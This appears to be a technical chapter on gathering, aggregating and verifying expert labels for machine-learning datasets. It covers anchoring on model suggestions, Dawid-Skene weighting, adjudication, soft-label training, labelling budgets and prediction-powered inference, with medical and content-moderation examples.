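Labellers can be given only the inputs the model will see, or extra information as well. Extra information usually helps if the true target is a fact about the world. Rewording the question would not have made swelling easier for the retinal specialists to see in a flat photograph, but a labeller who also sees a later scan can give a better label. The model can still learn to predict that label from the photograph, though it won't always succeed, because some of what the labeller used may not be detectable in the model's inputs.

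Later information can bias labellers when they are asked what a competent person should have concluded at the time. Someone who knows that a patient died will find it hard to judge whether the first X-ray justified an alarm. Labellers also shouldn't see an earlier decision if their judgement is supposed to be independent of it.

People given too little context fill the gaps themselves. In *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), labellers saw the news outlet's tweet and the full article alongside each reader's comment. By contrast, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had psychiatrists judge chatbot replies to single messages, without the history and body language that clinicians normally rely on. The psychiatrists disagreed a great deal, perhaps partly because each had to imagine the patient.

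### Showing a model's suggestion first

Many teams now have a language model propose labels and ask people to correct them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers to study the effects of this practice. The workers assigned themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, to quotes from community conversations. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

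Without suggestions, the majority chose only 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked, compared with 81–87% when workers saw GPT-4's picks first. The number of quotes given the theme "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19 out of 200. With suggestions, workers felt more confident but were no faster.

This is a serious problem if the labels are used to test the model. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although the model was the same. Some of the suggestions may have been improvements, since themes are a matter of interpretation and the unassisted crowd could also be wrong. But the experiment doesn't show whether they were, and a developer who sees only the assisted labels can't tell either.

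Other evidence suggests weaker anchoring but is harder to interpret. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), on hate speech that combines images and text, reports almost the same agreement between labellers with a model's hints (kappa 0.59) as without them (0.57), and concludes that the hints had a negligible effect. Strong anchoring would usually raise agreement, so this is some evidence against it. However, the two figures come from different items, and agreement doesn't show whether the labels moved towards the model's. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelling video accepted only 24% of a model's suggested segments unchanged, but they never deleted one. They may have been adjusting the model's segments when they would otherwise have created their own.

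Reviewing suggestions is also difficult when there is a right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of company emissions. The researchers had planted the errors, and reviewers caught 82% of garbled numbers but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions. Those who had to type in a correct value made fewer corrections, so they accepted more wrong suggestions and overturned fewer right ones. People sceptical of AI were more accurate than enthusiasts, and a bonus for accuracy had no clear effect. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how the same people would have done without them.

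It seems safest to collect test labels without suggestions. If suggestions are worth using for the training labels, having a random sample labelled without them will show how much they change the answers.

### Writing and revising the guidelines

Better instructions can greatly improve agreement between labellers. Nakamura and two colleagues, all PhD students, independently labelled texts from 14 political science studies. On one task, about an adversary's domestic politics, their agreement was only about 0.27 on Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but handles more than two labellers. They then wrote clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and advice on mixed cases. When they labelled the same texts again, alpha was about 0.64.

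Some of that gain may not carry over to other labellers, because these labellers had written the new instructions and had seen the texts before. But most of the recent language models, which had neither advantage, also agreed better with the humans under the new instructions. Two small models did worse, apparently because they couldn't handle the longer instructions. Complicated guidelines can be a problem for people too, because crowd workers on small tasks tend not to read them, according to Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*.

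Questions about visible behaviour get more consistent answers than questions about what someone meant or felt. Kumar's team asked three communication experts to judge 200 supportive conversations. They agreed well on whether the supporter gave practical advice (a median kappa of 0.77, with partial credit for near misses) but poorly on whether a response communicated an understanding of the other person's experiences (0.29). *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a paper on evaluative language, adds that guidelines must specify whether implicit cases count.

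A researcher can take this too far. A rule such as "count the word *security*" would produce near-perfect agreement on whether a speech is about security but would miss much of what the researcher wanted to know.

### Specialists, generalists and crowds

The choice of labellers depends on what their answers are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for people who rate chatbot replies. They may extend the developer's own judgement, provide evidence about some matter of fact, or have the authority to decide because they represent the public. A developer who wants labellers to extend its own judgement should pick people who apply its guidelines as it would. If it wants evidence, it should pick people who know the subject. If it wants labellers to decide on the public's behalf, it should pick people who represent those affected, whatever their qualifications.

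In recent comparisons, crowds have done worse than trained people on tasks that depend on knowledge. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the median kappa between experts was 0.58. Kappa between experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.60, and crowd workers were less reliable than either. Nakamura and colleagues likewise found that 165 crowd workers agreed with the three PhD students less than recent language models did. Specialists were not obviously better than the students, however. On two of the topics, as far as the team could tell, the students disagreed with subject specialists no more than they disagreed with one another. For tasks like these, a careful generalist with good instructions may do as well as a specialist, and money might be better spent on the instructions than on specialists.

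These figures measure only agreement, and they can't be applied to tasks where an untrained person wouldn't know what to look for, such as reading a scan.

Even highly qualified people may disagree. In Jafari's study, three certified psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 chatbot replies on eight factors. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the common minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Three people are too few to show how psychiatrists in general would split, but these three differed so consistently that more ratings from them would not have helped.

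Some expert disagreements are easier to settle. The raters for *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), who scored critiques of philosophical positions, resolved most of their large disagreements by discussion. The next section covers whether to use discussion, a vote or something else.

Chatbot developers increasingly pay people with advanced degrees to rate their models' answers. In *Expertise as Proxy*, Pota interviewed raters who work through platforms such as Surge AI and Outlier, where an "expert" is someone with a master's degree or doctorate in a relevant field. Pota argues that this works tolerably in science and mathematics, where there is usually one correct answer, but that in the humanities it reduces expertise to remembering facts. It is also unclear how the platforms grant expert status, and they withdraw it arbitrarily. Interviews can't establish whether degree holders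 label less accurately than other people, but the criticism is a good reason to ask for evidence that they label more accurately. A short test on cases with known answers is more direct evidence than a degree that someone can do the task.

### A pilot before the main labelling

A pilot can reveal most of these problems while they are still easy to fix. The procedure below draws on recommendations by Nakamura and colleagues, with some additions.

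1. Write the question as the model's user would ask it, and draw about 50 to 100 cases at random. Keep them out of the final test set.
2. Have at least three people from each candidate group label every case independently, without seeing a model's suggestion. Shuffle the order, hide a few repeats, and offer an "unclear" option. If two wordings both seem reasonable, assign them at random.
3. Calculate agreement for each question and list the cases that divided people. An overall average can hide one bad question among several good ones. Compare how often each person says "yes" and how often they repeat their own answer.
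4. Interview the labellers about the divided cases, and about a few on which they agreed, since they may have agreed for different reasons. Find out whether each disagreement came from a slip, missing information, an unclear rule or a real difference in values. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a written alternative, in which experts give a label and a reason for each contested case without seeing any model's prediction.
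5. Revise the question, the guidelines or the information on screen. Rewording can fix an unclear rule. For a difference in values, the developer has to decide whose view the model should follow.
6. Repeat with new cases and, if possible, new labellers, because the first group has learned from the interviews. Language models can help to find further hard cases, since the texts on which they disagree with one another tend to divide people too.
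7. Stop when clearer instructions no longer settle the remaining disagreements. Then fix the wording and layout, and keep a copy of both with the data.

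## Combining labels when experts disagree

Clear instructions settle only some disagreements between labellers, and most training methods expect a single label for each case. The simplest way to get one is a majority vote. Suppose three labellers are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. Adding more such labellers would bring the figure closer to 100%.

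Real labellers tend to find the same cases hard, which reduces the gain from majority voting. Suppose each labeller is right on 80% of cases, all of them get the same 10% wrong, and their mistakes on the rest are independent. The majority of three is then right on 87% of cases, and adding more labellers cannot raise that above 90%. If all the mistakes fall on the same 20% of cases, voting does not improve accuracy at all. Voting lowers accuracy on cases that most labellers get wrong. If three labellers each have a 40% chance of being right on a case, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

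Panels of language models have this problem too. OpenTrain AI, a website, summarises a test in which nine leading models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine votes provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

### Weighting labellers by their error rates

A vote counts every labeller equally, which wastes information if some are much better than others. Suppose a labeller with 95% accuracy says that a patient is ill, and two labellers with 65% accuracy say "healthy". If illness and health were equally likely beforehand, and the three make their mistakes independently, the odds that the patient is ill are

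$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \frac{0.35}{0.65} \times \frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 5.5$$

to 1, against the majority vote. It would take five of the weaker labellers to outvote the stronger one. The starting odds matter as well. If only 10% of such patients are ill, the same three answers leave "healthy" more likely.

Usually nobody knows the labellers' error rates, because the true labels are missing. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the error rates and the true labels together. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formulas, which amount to these steps:

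1. Guess the true labels. A common starting point is the share of votes, so a patient whom two out of three labellers call ill has a two-thirds chance of being ill.
2. Treat those guesses as if they were correct, and estimate how often each labeller gives each answer when the truth is "ill" and when it is "healthy". A patient with a two-thirds chance of being ill counts as two-thirds of an ill patient and one-third of a healthy one. Estimate how common illness is in the same way.
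3. Use these rates to work out new probabilities for every patient, as in the calculation above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In symbols, step 3 is

$$P(y_i = k) \propto \pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(z_{im} \mid k)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the estimated share of cases in class $k$, and $\theta_m(z_{im} \mid k)$ is the estimated chance that labeller $m$ gives the answer they gave on case $i$ when the truth is $k$. Because the method keeps separate rates for each class, it can learn that a labeller often misses disease but almost never raises a false alarm. That labeller's "ill" then counts for much more than their "healthy".

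Later methods make different assumptions about labellers. GLAD gives each case its own difficulty and sets the chance of a correct answer at $1/(1 + e^{-\alpha\beta})$, where $\alpha$ is the labeller's ability and $\beta$ is how easy the case is. MACE is designed to detect spammers. It assumes that people either give the true label or produce noise, as *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) explains.

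Dawid–Skene can in principle work for yes-or-no labels with three labellers whose answers carry some information, according to *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026). Its repeated steps can settle on a solution that isn't the best, so it is sensible to try several starting points.

The method also assumes that labellers' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. In the example above, if one of the two weaker labellers had copied the other, their answers would count as one, and the odds of illness would be about 10 to 1 rather than 5.5 to 1.

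The damage is greater when the method has to estimate the error rates itself. Suppose the two weaker labellers learned the same bad rule and always give the same answer. They win every vote, so the first round of estimates makes them look perfect and makes the labeller who is 95% accurate look unreliable. Later rounds reinforce this mistake. The final labels are 65% accurate, although the method reports near certainty, and collecting more cases doesn't help.

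Cases with known answers can break this circle. *VGGSounder* (2025), which introduces a test set for models that process sound and video, fixed the labels of a trusted subset, used that subset to set each labeller's starting error rates, and then ran Dawid–Skene on the rest. This helps only if the trusted labels don't contain the same mistake.

### Settling disagreements by discussion

Medical researchers often resolve disagreements by adjudication, in which experts discuss a case until they agree. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared adjudication with voting in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. Three retinal specialists independently graded 1,958 photographs on a five-point scale for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They then reviewed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

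The individual specialists had caught between 74% and 82% of the cases that the consensus graded as moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of their original grades caught 88%, and the other 12% were found only through discussion. Each specialist had a specificity of 99%, so false alarms were rare and most of the errors were missed cases. A majority vote doesn't correct these misses when only one specialist noticed the disease.

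In the discussions, the specialists also found errors that extra votes might not have fixed. Dust on a camera lens can appear in many photographs and look like a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. When judging swelling in the centre of the retina, some specialists had been counting deposits up to two disc diameters away instead of one. Others distinguished moderate from severe disease differently until the group agreed on more precise definitions.

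The same three specialists produced both sets of grades, so these percentages measure how much discussion changed their minds, not how accurate they were. Discussion also can't supply information that is missing from a photograph. The panel still judged swelling from deposits, a sign that proved unreliable when Varadarajan's team compared it with scans.

Krause's team trained their model on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades and used 3,737 adjudicated photographs only to choose settings such as image resolution. The model's AUC for moderate or worse disease rose from about 0.94 to 0.986. Much of the gain may have come from sharper images and more training data, so the study doesn't isolate the benefit of adjudication. But it suggests that a small adjudicated set can be enough to choose settings for a model trained on much cheaper labels.

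Later studies confirm that graders vary widely. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues (2022) had three Polish specialists, none with special training in grading photographs, assess 335 patients. The specialists gave identical grades to 58% of eyes, but nearly all of those were healthy. Of the 36 patients with more than mild disease, they agreed on the severity of only two. They agreed much more often on the simpler question of whether the disease was more than mild, giving the same answer for 309 of the 335 patients.

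Many teams save money by adjudicating only the disagreements, on the assumption that agreed labels are right. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, tested that assumption in Thailand's national screening programme. Their panel mainly reviewed photographs on which a model and the local grader disagreed, plus a random 5% of those on which they agreed. The panel overturned 3.8% of the agreed decisions about moderate or worse disease. Agreed cases are so numerous that correcting for these errors cut the graders' estimated sensitivity from 73% to 61% and the model's from 97% to 86%. Teams that adjudicate disagreements should therefore also send the panel a random sample of agreed cases.

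Adjudication is slow, but experts can do it without meeting. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, panels using an online tool reached nearly the same grades as the baseline procedure, with weighted kappas of 0.92 to 0.96. Panels that recorded specific features of each image needed fewer rounds to agree.

### Training on the spread of answers

Voting, weighting and discussion usually end in one label, but a model can also learn from the spread of answers. If seven out of ten people call a comment offensive, the developer can train the model to output 70% rather than a plain "offensive". The usual training loss for one case is

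$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of labellers who chose answer $k$ and $q_k$ is the probability that the model gives it. The loss is smallest when the two match. With a single label, $p_k$ is 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the others, so training pushes the model towards certainty even on cases that split the labellers.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) compared the main methods on several language and image datasets. When each case had many labels from good labellers, training on the spread of labels beat training on a combined label or even the dataset's official "gold" label. This was true both for matching the official label and for matching the spread. When labels were fewer or worse, training on a mixture of official labels and spreads generally worked best for matching the official label.

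A few labels don't reliably show how much people disagree. If 70% of people would say "offensive" and 30% would not, three randomly chosen labellers will all agree 37% of the time.

Disagreement is informative when a case allows more than one answer. Uma's team gives the example of a city photograph whose official label is "inside city", although two out of three labellers chose "tall building". Both labels are reasonable. But 70% agreement on a label can mean that the case is clear and three in ten labellers weren't paying attention. A model trained to match that split will be less confident than it should be. For one dataset in the survey, labellers identified what pronouns and similar expressions refer to. There was some disagreement on 64% of items, but ambiguity explained only about one in eight of those.

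Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that a single rater may consider several ratings reasonable. If raters must choose one answer, an even split could mean that everyone accepts both answers and picks one arbitrarily, or that each half thinks the other half is wrong. Asking raters to mark every acceptable answer would distinguish the two cases.

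### Testing whether a task has one right answer

Chew and colleagues propose a way to find out where disagreement comes from. They model labeller $i$'s tendency to label case $j$ correctly on occasion $t$ as

$$Y^*_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true label, and the other terms are three sources of error: $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the case; $\rho_i$ is the labeller's lasting tendencies, such as carelessness or lack of expertise; and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is noise from the occasion, such as tiredness. For tasks without a single truth, they add another term, $\delta_{ij}$, for the labeller's own stable reading of the case, so the target becomes $\mu_j + \delta_{ij}$.

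They fitted versions of this model to VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four people had decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their answers. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had given it.

The results depended heavily on what counted as an error. When an error meant departing from the consensus, errors varied more between sentence pairs (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between labellers (0.30). The odds of an error were also about nine times higher on ambiguous pairs, but that figure is partly circular, because the researchers called a pair ambiguous if the labellers had accepted more than one answer to it. When an error meant an answer that the same person later rejected, errors varied greatly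 between labellers (1.19) and hardly at all between sentence pairs (0.05).

Chew's team tested for a single shared truth by modelling the chance that one person, the judge, would accept another's answer. They split the variation in acceptance into four parts.

| Source of variation | Variance | What a large value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pair | 0.94 | Some cases are hard for everyone |
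| Judge | 1.16 | Some people are stricter than others |
| Labeller | 0.02 | Some people give worse answers than others |
| Combination of labeller and judge | 0.23 | Some people share a way of reading |

If the variance between cases is far larger than the other components, the task behaves as though each case has one correct answer, and combining the answers makes sense. If differences between people or combinations of people dominate, the developer should consider keeping the individual answers. Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr is closer to the second situation, and that all four components of their model appear in the data.

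The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. The variance between cases is nearly as large as the variance between judges, and a strict judge may agree with a lenient one about the best answer. The variance for combinations is better evidence of different readings, but it includes people judging their own answers, which they may be inclined to accept. Chew's team also acknowledge that two people may agree because they share a bad shortcut. The "occasions" in the model were two ways of scoring the same answer, so they reveal little about noise from tiredness or distraction. The study had only four labellers, so it is best read as a demonstration of the method. Its most useful lesson for other teams is to have people review one another's answers, and their own, after a delay.

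### What voting does to minority judgements

When people disagree because they hold different views, a vote removes the less common view, and larger panels remove it more thoroughly. Suppose 30% of people would find a certain kind of joke sexist. If one randomly chosen person labels each joke, 30% of the labels will be "sexist". With a majority vote among three people the figure falls to 22%, and among eleven to 8%. Dawid–Skene can suppress the less common view even more, because it treats someone who often disagrees with the rest as inaccurate and gives their labels less weight on every case.

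*Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard, 2024) compares ways of combining labels in two datasets of social media posts. In the first, three trained annotators could each assign a post to only one of 11 kinds of sexism. Five of the subtler or more harmful kinds, including threats and backhanded compliments, made up 26% of labels when the researchers used the choice with the fewest votes, but only 11% when they used the majority's choice. Most annotators chose the kind that was easiest to spot, such as a slur.

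Some of those minority labels must have been mistakes. An expert put the same five kinds at 12%, close to the majority's figure, which could mean either that the expert overlooked the same things as the majority or that many minority labels were wrong. In the second dataset, a reviewer examined 100 posts on which annotators disagreed and judged 69% of the disagreements to be valid differences of opinion. The test was lenient, since a label passed if someone could justify it.

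Models sometimes exaggerated the effect of the voting rule. In the second dataset, switching from majority to minority labels raised the share of test posts labelled "sexist" from 31% to 34%. Training models on minority instead of majority labels raised the share they predicted to be sexist from 31% to 43% for one type of model and from 28% to 49% for another. In the first dataset, condescending explanations made up 3.3% of the majority labels in the test data but only 0.15% of predictions by models trained on majority labels, perhaps because there were too few training examples.

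Pandya and colleagues recommend choosing the rule for combining labels to suit the use. A forum that tolerates no sexism might act on one well-founded objection, while a general platform might require most of its users to agree before it removes a post. Keeping every individual label makes it possible to change the rule later without relabelling the data.

### More labels per case or more cases

A team that can afford 3,000 labels could label 3,000 cases once or 1,000 cases three times. The better choice depends on whether the labels are for testing or training.

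Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, one label per case is best for testing which of two yes-or-no models is more accurate. Suppose each label is right with probability $q$, and the better model's accuracy is higher by $\varepsilon$. If labelling errors are independent of the models' errors, the better model's average lead on the test is $(2q - 1)\varepsilon$. At 80% label accuracy, that is $0.6\varepsilon$. Taking the majority of three labels raises label accuracy to 89.6% and the lead to $0.79\varepsilon$, an increase of 32%. Even under the most favourable conditions, the increase is at most 50%. Using those labels on three times as many cases instead reduces random variation in the average by a factor of √3, which increases the lead relative to that variation by about 73%.

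This comparison gives the intuition rather than the proof. Dorner and Hardt also checked more than four billion combinations of settings numerically and found no counterexample. Their result covers only yes-or-no labels that are more likely right than wrong on every case, so it doesn't apply when most labellers are likely to get a case wrong. They note that several labels per case may still be better if the team needs to know a model's exact accuracy, if new cases are expensive to obtain, or if labelling errors favour the worse model. The last could happen if that model had trained on part of the test set and learned its labelling errors.

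*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that human ratings gave consistently more stable rankings when each document was rated once than when half as many documents were each rated twice.

The best number of labels per case depends on whether the test measures plain accuracy or how well a model predicts the spread of opinion. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated comparisons between models using patterns of disagreement from five real datasets. One label per case or very few usually worked best for plain accuracy, while the best number was usually above ten for measures that compare whole spreads. For those measures, 1,000 labels in total were often enough to detect a difference between models. But some of these designs are extreme. In the simulation based on toxic comments, the best design for one such measure used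 120 labels per case, which leaves about eight cases, too few to represent the variety of real comments. The team did not check the simulations by collecting new labels. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) adds that budgets need to be larger once the analysis allows for differences between individual raters.

The best way to collect and combine labels for training depends on how noisy the labels are and on the model. Training already averages out some random error across similar cases, as a later section explains, which favours labelling more cases over collecting more labels for each one. Chen and colleagues (2021), in an experiment reviewed by Dorner and Hardt, found that more cases beat cleaner labels when they trained language models on realistically noisy data. But Sheng and colleagues (2008) found the reverse for some decision-tree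 models when the labels were very noisy. If a case already has several labels, it may be better to train on all of them than on the majority's choice, especially where disagreement is common. The majority's choice can be safer when the model is a poor match for how the labels arose.

The best mix of labels also depends on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared good labels at a notional $1 each with weaker ones at 10 cents, averaging the results over five language tasks. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets of $64 or less, a mixture worked best from $256 to $1,024, and buying only good labels worked best above that. The prices were arbitrary, so the thresholds won't carry over to other projects.

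Whatever the final split, Dorner and Hardt recommend starting with several labels per case on a small sample, because single labels can't show whether people disagree. A team that has run a pilot already has these labels and can collect one label per case for most of the test set. If the model has to learn or reproduce the spread of answers, the team also needs a set of cases with many labels each.

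## Checking expert labels against what they stand for

Combining labels cannot remove an error that all the labellers make. To find such an error, a team needs information from another source, ideally a verified subset, which is a small sample of cases for which someone has measured the true target or something much closer to it. The scans that showed how often specialists misjudge swelling in the retina provided such measurements. If nobody can measure the target for any case, the team can still run weaker tests and work out how large a shared error would have to be to change its conclusion.

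### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

Verifying even a few dozen cases can overturn a conclusion. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) follows up the team's earlier experiment, in which 79 specialists in natural language processing rated research ideas without knowing whether a researcher or a language model had written them. The specialists scored the language model's ideas higher. But a high score is only a proxy for good research, so the team had people carry out some of the ideas.

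The study recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea from their chosen topics. People had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers had three months to carry out the ideas and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the core method, and each submitted code and a four-page paper. Then 58 specialists, who again did not know where the ideas came from, reviewed the projects on a form much like the original one, with four or five reviewers per project.

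| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, which eliminated their lead. The AI ideas ended up scoring slightly lower, but that difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. It is significant on most measures when each review counts as a separate observation, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. The study therefore doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

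Reviewers' comments suggest a reason. Reviewers who had only a proposal often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. Reviewers of finished projects could see whether there was an improvement, and also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs.

Human ideas scored almost the same for effectiveness before and after, so the first reviewers had been about right on average. But the correlation between an idea's two effectiveness scores was only 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas. Labels can therefore have almost no average error and still be nearly useless for ranking cases. These correlations are rough, because with 24 ideas, 0.17 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54, and noise in both sets of reviews pulls the figures towards zero.

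The later scores are also expert judgements rather than the true target, although effectiveness is close to a factual measure because reviewers compared a method's results with those of existing methods. *IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that carrying out an idea also tests the skill of whoever does the work, as well as the quality of the idea. Reviewers judged the two groups of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas and their code equally good, which makes it less likely that the AI ideas went to less capable researchers. However, people spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human one. In six AI projects, the researchers also replaced a planned human evaluation with a cheaper automatic one, but leaving those projects out did not change the conclusions.

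Blinding may have been imperfect too. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tested newer models, reviewers flagged 86% of AI proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of human papers. Si's reviewers may also have recognised AI ideas, but this would distort the result only if their suspicions affected scores differently in the two rounds. The ideas they reviewed were all about ways of prompting language models, so reviewers may make different errors about other kinds of research.

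### Drawing the subset

Verification rarely takes 100 hours per case, but it nearly always takes much more work than an expert label, so the choice of cases matters. The simplest method is to pick them at random. The experts should label cases as usual, without knowing which ones will be checked, and the checkers should not see the experts' labels.

A random sample may contain few errors to learn from. A team can instead verify more of the cases that are likely to be wrong, such as those on which an expert and a model disagree, provided that it knows each case's chance of selection. It then weights each verified case by one divided by that chance. Suppose an expert and a model disagree on 500 cases out of 10,000. The team verifies all 500, plus a random 5% of the other 9,500, which is 475. The expert is wrong on 200 of the first group and 19 of the second. Without weights, the expert's error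 rate would be 219 / 975, or 22%. But each of the 19 errors represents 20 cases, so the estimated rate is (200 + 380) / 10,000, or 5.8%, with about two-thirds of the errors in cases where the model agreed with the expert.

The verified cases were often chosen for other reasons. Doctors take biopsies from the moles that worry them, and moderators send flagged posts to senior reviewers. This is the selective labels problem again, and weighting can't fix it if selection depended on the truth in a way the records don't explain. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with data on house prices. Every method they tried gave biased estimates, including averaging the verified cases.

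### Combining many expert labels with a few verified ones

A verified subset can do more than reveal a shared error. It can also correct estimates made from the full set of labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general way of doing this for a model's predictions, building on an older technique from survey sampling. The arithmetic is the same for an expert's labels. To estimate an average, such as the share of comments that are harmful, the formula is

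$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (L_i - T_i)$$

where the first sum covers the $N$ cases that have only a proxy label $L$, and the second covers the $n$ verified cases, for which the true value $T$ is also known. The first term is the average label. The second is the average error of the labels, which the formula subtracts.

Suppose moderators label 10,400 comments, and a panel also labels 400 of them, picked at random, using a much fuller procedure. The moderators label 80 of those 400 comments harmful (20%), but the panel labels 60 harmful (15%), so the moderators' rate is 5 percentage points too high. They label 22% of the other 10,000 comments harmful, so the corrected estimate is 22 − 5 = 17%.

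The 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(L - T)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(L)}{N}}$$

If the moderators and the panel disagreed on 36 of the 400 comments, the combined estimate would be 17% ± 3.0 points. The panel's verdicts alone would give 15% ± 3.5 points, and the moderators' labels alone would give 22% ± 0.8 points. The moderators' interval is by far the narrowest, but it is the only one that does not account for the moderators' shared error.

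A later version of the method gives the proxy labels a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar T_n + \lambda(\bar L_N - \bar L_n)$$

Here $\bar T_n$ and $\bar L_n$ are averages over the verified cases, and $\bar L_N$ is the average over the rest. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the proxy labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even when the proxy is biased. The team can therefore choose the value that makes the interval narrowest. In the example, that value is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 16.2% ± 2.5.

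The improvement depends on how closely the labels match the true values. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) showed in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that the number of verified cases needed falls by a proportion of roughly $R^2$, the squared correlation between proxy and true values. The moderators' labels have an $R^2$ of about 0.49, so 400 verified comments with these labels are about as informative as 750 without them.

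Chen and colleagues worked through three medical examples, using models' predictions as the proxy. For average blood pressure, predictions with an $R^2$ of 0.26 reduced the number of measurements needed from 187 to 142. For the balance between two types of pancreatic cell, $R^2$ was 0.98, but the number fell only from 785 to 306, because the rule assumes a very large pool of unverified cases and this pool had 500. For the prevalence of melanoma in images of skin, the number fell only from 1,334 to 1,296. The model's AUC was 0.83, but only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma, and for an outcome that rare, $R^2$ was below 0.05. A team verifying the prevalence of something rare should therefore expect to need many verified cases, even if its labels look good. The formulas become unreliable with fewer than about 20 verified cases.

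The method also requires that the proxy labels be produced without using the verified answers. If a team trains a model on the verified cases and then uses the same cases to correct the model's predictions, its errors will look too small and the intervals will be too narrow. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping. The same problem would arise if the experts had already learned the answers to those cases.

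### Estimating the error separately for each group

Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't correct a comparison between groups whose scores are off by different amounts. In the study of research ideas, if the later scores are taken as correct, reviewers had overrated effectiveness by 0.05 points for human ideas and 1.88 points for AI ideas, an average of 1.07 across all 43 ideas. Subtracting 1.07 from every score would have left the AI ideas' lead unchanged, while subtracting each group's own error removes it.

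Correcting each group separately takes more verified cases than making one overall correction. With 400 verified comments, the platform can estimate its moderators' average error to within about 2.9 points. If half the comments are in English and half in Spanish, and moderators err about as often in each language, the platform can estimate the difference between the two average errors only to within 5.8 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many verified comments. If one group is small, it makes sense to verify a larger share of it and weight the groups to correct for this in any overall estimate.

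### Checking the subset before trusting the correction

All of these corrections assume that the verified cases represent the rest, possibly after weighting. In *proxymate*, Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) describe a four-level procedure that Meta uses to check this assumption first.

1. **Representativity.** Do the verified cases resemble the population, and if not, can weighting fix the difference?
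2. **Unit.** Does the proxy track the true value case by case?
3. **Estimate.** Does the proxy give the same overall answer, such as the same prevalence?
4. **Domain.** Does the relationship between the proxy and the true value hold across periods, places or experiments? With fewer than five of these to compare, the procedure treats the answer as unreliable.

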